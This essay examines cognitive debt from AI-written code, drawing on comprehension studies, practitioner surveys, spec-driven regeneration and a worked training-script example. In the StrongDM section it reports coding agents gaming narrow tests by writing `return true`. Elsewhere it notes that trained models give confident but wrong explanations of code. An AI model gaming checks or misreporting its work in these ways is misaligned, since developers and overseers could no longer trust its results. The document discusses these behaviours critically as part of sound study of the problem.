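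Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, whose quiz scores ranged from 24 to 86 per cent. Developers who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions scored higher. But there were only about 26 AI users, or roughly four per pattern, and they chose how to use the AI. The random assignment supports the overall difference in scores, but not the conclusion that a particular way of using AI protects learning.

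Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow, says the trial partly tested whether developers understood the code they had just written. But the quiz covered seven concepts from the Trio library, so it mainly tested whether they could use Trio again. A developer could do well on it and still forget why their own program waits for one operation before starting another.

### Passing more tests without understanding more

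In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao and colleagues gave participants tasks on a code base somebody else had written, with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Participants worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but the researchers detected no improvement in how well participants understood the code.

According to Oertel and colleagues, only 15 people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in comprehension from using Copilot. It still shows that people can pass more tests without a visible rise in understanding. Participants who understood the code better also went back more often to inspect and revise it. The checking may have taught them about the code, or people who already understood it may have found more to check.

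Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website, some with a chatbot and others with a coding agent. The students with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what its parts were for. Questions about purpose come closer than planted faults do to testing whether people understand why the code is there. Both groups used AI, so the experiment compares how much work the students handed over and doesn't show whether they would have understood more without AI.

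By contrast, in a study of 21 participants, Alakmeh and others found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with AI and people who worked without it. But some of those who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and then struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned. Together, these small studies make it likely that people who delegate most of the work understand the resulting code less well. They don't reliably show how much less, especially with current agents, which need less correction than the chat models in the two larger experiments. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could increase the debt by leaving less for the developer to fix, or reduce it by writing code closer to what the developer expects.

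### The next person to open the file

Everyone who answered the questions above had worked on the code themselves. A maintainer who inherits the code is more like Oertel and colleagues' participants in the unseen condition, who needed about twice as long per fault as people who had generated the code. An AI had written two of the three unseen methods, and the third came from a public library.

That comparison shows how much a newcomer lacks, but not whether AI-written code is harder for newcomers than human-written code. To find out, researchers would have to give newcomers both kinds of code to change. Participants' impressions are unreliable evidence. One participant found the unseen code easier than their own generated code and thought this was because a human had written it, but a model had generated both.

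People who maintain AI-written code report difficulties. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who build coding agents. Most worked at large technology companies, and nearly all also used agents in their daily work. One complained that agents add `if` statements to large blocks of code instead of reorganizing them, even when an agent wrote the original block. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, beside an old function that nothing called, and had to understand both versions. Human programmers also leave such problems behind, and the interviews didn't measure how often either does.

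### What teams do when they can't keep up

Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said the volume of code was a large part of the problem. One said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Some teams knowingly put off understanding code because it worked and they had a deadline.

When such code fails, some developers ask an AI to diagnose and fix the bug, then run the regression tests. Lyu and colleagues say this works around the debt without reducing it. In their survey of 80 other people who build agents, 53.9 per cent rated the practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices in the study.

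A somewhat more popular idea, with 67.1 per cent, is to keep the specifications, tests and tools, and have an AI regenerate the code when the team needs a new version. Naur also wanted new teams to discard old program text, but he expected the programmers to build a theory of the program as they solved the problem again. If an agent does the work, the team may not build that theory. The new code will also lack the 30-day exemption unless somebody put it in the specification or a test.

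Not knowing why code is the way it is causes problems for agents too. One interviewee could ask a colleague for the reason, but the model could not. In the survey, 83.5 per cent thought it effective to have the agent stop and ask a person instead of guessing.

Tavantzis and colleagues, including Storey, gathered further advice from 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles, published between February 2025 and September 2026. The sources repeatedly warn that people can lose their understanding of code without noticing, because the code works and the tests pass. This fits Oertel and colleagues' experiment, in which both kinds of code had passed the hidden tests. The review can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for discussions of it.

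Many of the recommended practices make people explain code before they accept it. One article describes an agent that quizzes the developer about the code it wrote and blocks the change until they can explain it. This applies Chesterton's rule when developers add the code, which is much easier than reconstructing the reason for it years later. Other teams limit each change to what one person can review in a sitting, or record its assumptions and the alternatives they rejected.

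For code already in use, one source proposes a quarterly audit in which two engineers try to explain each frequently changed file that an AI wrote. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using the results to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know. These proposals are sensible, but the review gathers opinions and experiences and doesn't test whether any of the proposals works.

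AI can also help people recover an understanding of code, and several sources recommend asking it for explanations or walkthroughs. Storey cautions that a team may collect generated explanations without anyone learning from them. In her prototype, Cognitive Tours, readers follow a path that connects users' needs, design decisions, code, tests and unanswered questions. An AI suggests stops and looks for outdated ones, while people check the connections and decide what matters.

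### A change across 189 files that nobody reviewed

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a case in which nobody read the new code. Abenhaïm's program, an AI coding agent that runs inside a code editor, had 717,725 lines. If a user closed the panel that showed a running request, the program stopped the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the whole answer when reopened, without repeating any of it. But much of the program assumed that the panel stayed open.

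He described the problem to his agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agent wrote a specification. Fourteen further sessions compared this specification with the existing source code and made about 85 corrections, a total that includes his estimate for five sessions whose records he had lost. The list of affected files grew from 110 to 160. After a session that found nothing to correct, he froze the specification and had the agent write the code, which took under two and a half hours.

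Another 17 sessions compared the new code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two sessions in a row found nothing. Nobody ran the program until then. He saw no fault on the first run or in about thirty later sessions of use, and the existing unit tests, which didn't cover the new behaviour, still passed. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

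Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and he designed the method, carried out the work and judged the result. He acknowledges this, and that the study covers one case without a comparison. He has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of logs, but not the source code, so nobody else can repeat the work on the same program.

Thirty sessions without a fault are also weak evidence. If one session in ten exposed a fault, the chance of seeing none in thirty would still be about 4 per cent. The number of corrections per checking session didn't fall steadily either. The fifth session made 2, the eighth 13 and the fifteenth 10, and the last two found nothing to correct. Each session started afresh, but they all used the same model, so a fault that the model tends to overlook could survive all 17. None of them would flag a mistake in the frozen specification, because they used it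 to judge what was correct.

Abenhaïm kept what Storey calls intent debt low. The specification runs to 55 pages, and his request explained that the panel sometimes turned grey and made users lose their work. His cognitive debt is harder to judge because he only skimmed the specification but, like Sumner with Bun, knew things a newcomer would not. He had built the whole program himself over some 4,000 sets of changes, and he warned the agent about several difficulties in advance. The only later change he reports was to the interface and affected one file and its tests.

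### How much of this concerns machine-learning code

Hardly any of this evidence comes from programs that train models. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study wrote short methods with definite right answers, those in Shen and Tamkin's study learned a general Python library, and the students in Balepur's study built websites. Abenhaïm's program sends requests to an already trained model and displays the replies.

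The interviews by Lyu and colleagues come closest to showing how well people can follow training code that an AI wrote, because five of the 20 interviewees trained the language models used in coding agents. But the researchers asked how people work and didn't measure what anyone understood. They also don't report separately on how well those five could follow such code.

The experimental figures may not apply to such code. Participants could tell that a plus changed to a minus in an invoice was wrong by comparing the line with the description. But the averaging fault in the training libraries looked reasonable to many people who saw the code, and it took years to become widely known.

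The fallback of handing the repair to an AI and rerunning the regression tests is also less dependable there. An interviewee who builds the software around the models told Lyu and colleagues that the same version could get different scores on two runs, which made it impossible to tell a design flaw from chance. "The regression test itself is broken," the interviewee said, and running one after every change would be too expensive. The interviewee was talking about finished agents, but engineers who test training programs have the same two problems.

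## Whether tests and caution can replace understanding why

Suppose the lender has better luck than that interviewee, and its regression tests are cheap and give the same result on every run. A programmer who doesn't know the reason for anything in `late_fee` could then argue like this:

1. A change is safe if the program keeps the behaviour that people value, except where the programmer intends to alter it.
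2. People can observe any behaviour that they value.
3. Tests can sample that behaviour well enough to catch a loss.
4. The programmer can recognize the intended new result without knowing why the old code worked.

If all four premises are true, programmers can change code safely without understanding why it is the way it is. The argument fits a lot of successful work. The programmer who capped late fees at £25, for example, never had to find out why customers pay nothing on day 30.

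### The four premises

The first premise leaves open how the programmer finds out what people value. A test can record that the fee on day 30 is 0, but not whether anyone would mind if it changed. Keeping all existing behavior, valued or not, is sound until something outside the program changes. For example, if the billing program stops adding its own fee on day 30, the exemption loses its purpose.

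Another objection is that a programmer can keep all of a program's behaviour and still spoil its design, as Naur thought group B's patches would have done. However, a spoiled design makes later changes harder without making the current change unsafe, so a defender of the argument can accept this drawback.

The second premise is true only in the sense that some observation would reveal the loss, not that people would notice it in ordinary use. Debian's weak keys all worked, and the fault showed only when somebody compared keys from different runs. The two-second wait before a retry may matter only when the courier's website is overloaded. A tester can simulate an overloaded website, but will probably think to do so only if they already suspect what the wait is for.

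The third premise depends on the tests. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a language model short programming problems with their correct solutions and existing tests, and asked it for faulty versions that would still pass. It succeeded 87.7 per cent of the time on HumanEval and 79.1 per cent on MBPP, two of the collections that Dristi and Dwyer used. Those versions passed all the tests the model was given but failed a separate oracle. Because Kiele asked for faults that would pass the tests, these figures don't show how often an accidental mistake would. Dristi and Dwyer's figure of about one in five is a better guide to that.

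Kiele's method also helps defend the premise, because a programmer can turn each fault that gets through into a new test. With old code, the original program can serve as the oracle. Better tools can do more to support this premise than any of the other three.

The fourth premise holds for the fee cap, because anyone can check that no fee exceeds £25. It fails for the lender's new kind of loan, because the programmer doesn't know whether the fee on day 30 should be 0. It also fails when a training program's recorded loss falls from 1.5 to 1.1, because the change could be a repair or a new fault. A defender may reply that the programmer can ask somebody, which is good practice but works only if somebody else knows the reason.

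Programmers do often look for the reasons behind code. *ICPC25 Keynote*, a set of slides about how people understand programs, sorts questions that developers find hard to answer, with 42 about rationale and 26 about debugging. Nine of the 42 ask whether something was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". These counts show that developers want to know the reasons, but not how often a change goes wrong because they don't know them.

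The argument therefore works best when the programmer can describe success in terms of the old behaviour, such as "the same as before" or "the same, but never above £25". It is weakest when the program has to handle a situation that the old behaviour never covered.

### Grenning and Rahien on well-tested code

James Grenning writes in *Test Driven Development for Embedded C* that someone who understands code well enough to write a test for it probably understands it well enough to modify it, and that someone who can't write a test for it probably shouldn't modify it.

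Grenning treats the ability to write a test as a sign of understanding, which is a more modest claim than the replacement argument. It was a fairly good sign when programmers had to break the dependencies and choose the inputs themselves, but it is much weaker when an agent can write 400 tests while the programmer is away. Even a programmer who writes the tests by hand can follow Feathers's recipe and record the 0 on day 30 without knowing its purpose. Grenning tells programmers to capture the "current desirable behavior", which assumes that they can already tell which behaviour is desirable.

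The evidence better supports his warning about people who can't write a test. Some tests in the study by Haroon and colleagues failed even on unaltered programs because the model had misunderstood what the program did, and an agent that misunderstands a program is a poor choice to change it.

Ayende Rahien argues that well-tested code can still be legacy code, using the example of Rhino Mocks, a library he wrote around 2006. It has just under 1,000 tests, which cover 95 to 100 per cent of the code. The tests still pass, and he is confident that he could edit the library without accidentally breaking anything. But he built it for an early version of Microsoft's .NET platform, and it won't run on modern systems. To fix that, he would first have to rebuild his understanding of the code.

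He estimates that if a feature should ideally cost *X*, a team that knows an untested program would deliver it for 2 to 3 *X*. In a legacy project, the first feature would cost 10 *X* or more and the second perhaps 5 *X*. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, about half the cost of the first feature goes on getting started.

Rahien grants that the tests would make his changes safe, so his example doesn't refute the replacement argument. He disputes only that the tests would make the changes easy, and AI has since reduced the work this kind of change takes. In May 2026, Martin Fowler passed on an account of a group that had reproduced the behaviour of the GNU Cobol compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. He heard it at a private event and didn't know how good the compiler's tests were. Rhino Mocks might need more than translation, since the problem is how it generates code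 while it runs. But an agent could try many solutions and use the 1,000 tests to recognize one that worked.

### Regenerating code from a specification

Some programmers would not try to understand Rhino Mocks at all. Chad Fowler has been a developer for about 35 years and, according to Heavybit's *Ep. #11, Durable Systems, Disposable Code with Chad Fowler*, is chief technology officer at BlueYard Capital. In *Regenerative Software*, he argues that AI has made code so cheap that "instead of maintaining code, we can regenerate it". People would then trust evaluations of what the code does, regardless of who or what wrote it.

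His blog, The Phoenix Architecture, lists four things that a team must keep in order to delete part of a program and get it back:

- a specification of what the part should do
- evaluations that any version of it must pass
- a description of what neighbouring programs rely on
- a record of how and why the part came to be as it is

In *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026), Chad Fowler considers an unexplained index hint, an instruction that tells a database how to look something up. An agent rewriting the program might reasonably leave the hint out. The service could then become extremely slow, because somebody had added the hint three years earlier after the database used terrible lookup methods on real data. Fowler would record the lesson instead of the hint, perhaps as a requirement that 95 per cent of these queries finish within 100 milliseconds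 under real conditions. New code could meet that requirement in any way. He writes that "regeneration becomes amnesia" unless teams keep recording what they learn from running the software.

So he still thinks programmers need reasons, but he wants to move them out of the code and into records that outlast it. For the lender, "no customer pays two late fees on the same day" would be a much better record than a 0 on day 30, because it would also cover the new loan and a new billing program. But somebody has to discover that rule first, which is the original problem with inherited code. He also acknowledges that he hasn't seen a substantial production system that can reliably regenerate any part of itself.

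*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) states Gabriella Gonzalez's objection in its title. If writing a precise enough specification takes the same thought as programming, it saves a team little work. A vague specification can lead to inconsistent results, as a speaker at the consultancy Thoughtworks found when an AI sometimes added a database to a program and sometimes didn't.

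Chad Fowler answers with a point from Hillel Wayne, that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs and more detail only makes the set smaller. Two programs with different databases can meet the same detailed specification. A specification therefore needn't be a program, but it could still take as much work to write. Fowler hopes that agents will do some of that work by extracting possible rules from old code and keeping the records consistent, while people decide which rules matter. To decide that, people would need to understand why the rules exist.

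Drew Breunig took working from specifications to an extreme by publishing a software library that contained no code. In *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), he recounts what he got wrong and describes working from specifications as a feedback loop. Another developer, in *the machine kept the code*, no longer reads the code but reads the specifications, the decisions and the record of what failed. That developer has given up on understanding how the program works line by line, but makes some effort to remember why it has its present form.

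### Leaving the understanding to the AI

An AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, adopted the rule that people must not write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the code base. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. A language model helps judge what fraction of the runs would satisfy a user.

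This is a serious attempt to make the third premise true. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but effective. But McCarthy gives no failure rates, and using a model as the judge carries some risk. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models were more likely to overrate code by models than code by people. When they approved faulty code, the most common reason was that they had missed wrong behaviour (37 per cent of cases). Those models are now old, and StrongDM's judges assess what the software does, which may be easier than assessing its code.

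Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the two rules disrupt how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't ready for this. A company can accept responsibility for code that nobody there has read, but if the software gives a stranger access to a customer's files, the company may be unable to explain why or say what else has the same fault.

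Other advocates say that the AI understands the code. *lets say farewell to human readable code*, by a computer-science teacher, predicts that people will test programs from the outside. It argues that AI has one clear advantage over human authors of the code, which is that the AI programmer "can always be brought back to analyze or modify it".

That would be an advantage if a new session remembered the agent's reasons. In a talk that Martin Fowler summarizes, Jessica Kerr argues that it doesn't, so an agent can only test the code, much as a stranger would. The agent may be very capable, and its successor may be more so. Steve Yegge reports that Claude Fable 5 built a system that it then struggled with for a week, and that Fable 5.1 looked likely to fix it. He still expects every model to eventually build systems it can't understand, unless people tightly control the systems' size.

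Cindy Sridharan's account of three bug hunts is better evidence for delegation. In Fowler's summary, she used agents to find the causes of bugs in code she no longer understood. The agents found the causes, but with her help. Her most valuable contributions were choosing a comparison case without the bug, choosing a constraint, and rejecting an explanation that nobody had checked. This is one expert's report of three cases, but it shows that a person can direct an investigation without understanding the code. Experiments work well for finding the cause of a bug because that is a question about what the program does. They help less with finding out what a feature is for, which the agent may have to explain in words.

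### Checking an explanation by prediction

A programmer can check an AI's explanation of code even if they can't judge it by reading. They pick a small edit, ask the AI which tests will fail after it, then make the edit and run the tests.

The idea comes from research on how models explain their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) proposed judging an explanation by what it lets an observer predict about the model's answers to new inputs. A good explanation should apply to many new inputs and lead to correct predictions.

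Suppose an agent says that `late_fee` charges nothing from day 30 onwards. The programmer proposes changing `== 30` to `>= 30`. If the agent's explanation were right, this would make no difference, so the agent predicts that all five tests will pass. The 31-day test then fails because the fee drops from 16 to 0, and the programmer knows that the explanation was wrong.

Models make such mistakes. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), researchers deleted the line that moves an index forward in a sorting program, and the model's summary still claimed that the index moved. Another altered program printed the contents of a shopping cart after the label "Wallet: ", and the model described what the label suggested. Testing a single prediction about the output would probably have exposed either error.

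A correct prediction of which tests an edit will break is more informative when it is hard to guess. If an edit breaks exactly 3 of 40 tests, there are 9,880 possible sets of three, so an AI is unlikely to name the right set by luck. If the edit breaks all 40, or none, a guess might well be right. Test names like `test_no_fee_at_exactly_30_days` also make guessing easier, so the programmer should replace them with numbers. The AI must not be able to run the code before it answers.

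An AI can also predict well from the code alone, in which case its explanation may have contributed nothing. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by having an observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. A programmer could do the same with a second agent. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary models' explanations of their own odd behaviour didn't help observers. After training, the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong. They helped weak observers and misled strong ones. Models may do better at explaining a program they can read, but the result is a good reason to test a confident explanation before relying on it.

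Predicting the effect of an edit is probably fairly hard. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) asked models for inputs that would reach a chosen branch of a program. GPT-5 Mini did better when it could invent an input than when it had to alter a given one, apparently because it did not have to trace how a change would spread through the program.

A correct prediction is therefore evidence that the AI understands what depends on the edited line, at least as far as the tests can detect, but not that it understands why the line is there. Suppose one agent says that the 30-day branch prevents a double charge, and another says that it is there to keep a promise to customers. They will predict the same test results for every edit to `late_fee`, because they disagree only about facts outside the function.

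The programmer can test the explanation further by asking the agent for predictions about the world outside the code. If the branch prevents a double charge, the billing program should add a fee on day 30. If it keeps a promise, there should be a letter or a contract clause. If the agent says where to look and the programmer finds the evidence there, the explanation has real support. But only the agent has passed the test. The programmer may have learned very little from watching, and a new session would have to pass again.

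### An unexplained 0.125 in a training script

Suppose an agent has written a script that trains a small language model on customer reviews, eight at a time. It contains this line:

```
loss = 0.125 * total_loss(outputs, answers)
```

The function `total_loss` adds up the losses for the eight reviews. With the simple update rule, multiplying the loss by 0.125 multiplies every slope by 0.125, so it has the same effect as a learning rate one-eighth as large. Anyone who knows the rule can work that out, but nobody knows why the agent chose the number. There are at least three possible reasons:

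- It turns the total for eight reviews into an average.
- The agent tried several values in short runs and kept the one with the best score.
- The reviews contain many factual errors, and the agent wanted the model to learn from them slowly.

The prediction check can't distinguish these, because the script's arithmetic is the same for all three. How much this matters depends on what the engineer has to change.

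Porting the script to another framework hardly requires knowing why the constant is there. The engineer gives the old and new versions the same parameters and the same eight reviews, and compares the gradients. If the new framework's loss function returns the average where the old one returned the total, the new gradients will be one-eighth of the recorded ones, a difference no sensible tolerance would hide. The engineer can match the record by deleting the constant or by multiplying the average by eight to recover the total. A short trial run then checks speed and memory use, and exercises any code that runs only after the first few steps. Knowing why the constant is there would help only in choosing between the two repairs, which will give different results if somebody later changes the batch size.

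An engineer may also be able to fix a crash without understanding why the code was written as it was. Suppose the script stops at the end of the data because the last batch has five reviews and the code expects eight. The engineer can use recorded behaviour to check that a repair leaves every full batch unchanged, down to the last bit, and a trial run to check that the script now gets past the end. If the constant 0.125 is there to compute an average over eight reviews, the last batch needs 0.2 instead, but the engineer can avoid having to find out by dropping that batch. It would be different if the script crashed because its numbers grew too large. An engineer who stopped that by lowering the constant would also change how fast the model learns.

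The reason for the constant matters more when the engineer adds a second source of data, say eight pages of product manuals in every batch. One recorded result is still useful for checking that the new script behaves exactly like the old one when the engineer leaves the manuals out, but none can show how much the manuals should count. If the constant computes an average, it should become one-sixteenth and apply to everything. If it protects the model from errors in the reviews, the manuals should count for more than the reviews, perhaps eight times as much per text.

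The engineer can try both weightings and compare the models, with enough runs to allow for seed noise. However, one weighting may do better on reviews and the other on manuals, and somebody then has to decide what the model is for. The comparison can also mislead the engineer if it scores the models on other reviews with the same errors, because a model that has learned the errors will score well. An engineer who knew that the constant protected against errors would know to check the score against something more reliable.

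In the last change, the engineer trains a model a hundred times larger, on batches of 512 texts. The small model's recorded losses and gradients no longer apply, but some relationships should still hold, such as the rules that TrainCheck learned on two GPUs. If the engineer leaves the constant at 0.125, the script will multiply the average loss by 64 instead of 1. Training would probably fail within minutes, so a short trial would reveal the problem.

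A smaller error could go unnoticed for weeks. The engineer can look for the best constant at 3, 10 and 30 times the original size and extend the trend to 100, but can't check the result without doing the full run. If the constant computes an average, it should be 1/512 for this batch whatever the size of the model, and the engineer only has to search for the learning rate. If it was chosen because it did best in short runs, it suited the small model and is little guide to the large one. If it protects against errors, the engineer still has to decide how much the reviews should count. Trials can find good values for the sizes the engineer tried, but the engineer has to know why the constant was chosen to tell which rule should hold at other sizes.

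The engineer may find the reason in the session log. If the batch size was four when the agent first wrote 0.125, the constant probably wasn't meant to compute an average. If no log survives, the engineer can replace the line with one that explicitly computes the average, which gives the same numbers for batches of eight, and write down that this is now its purpose. If the agent was protecting the model from bad reviews, that protection may disappear at the next change, but the next engineer will at least know what the line is for.
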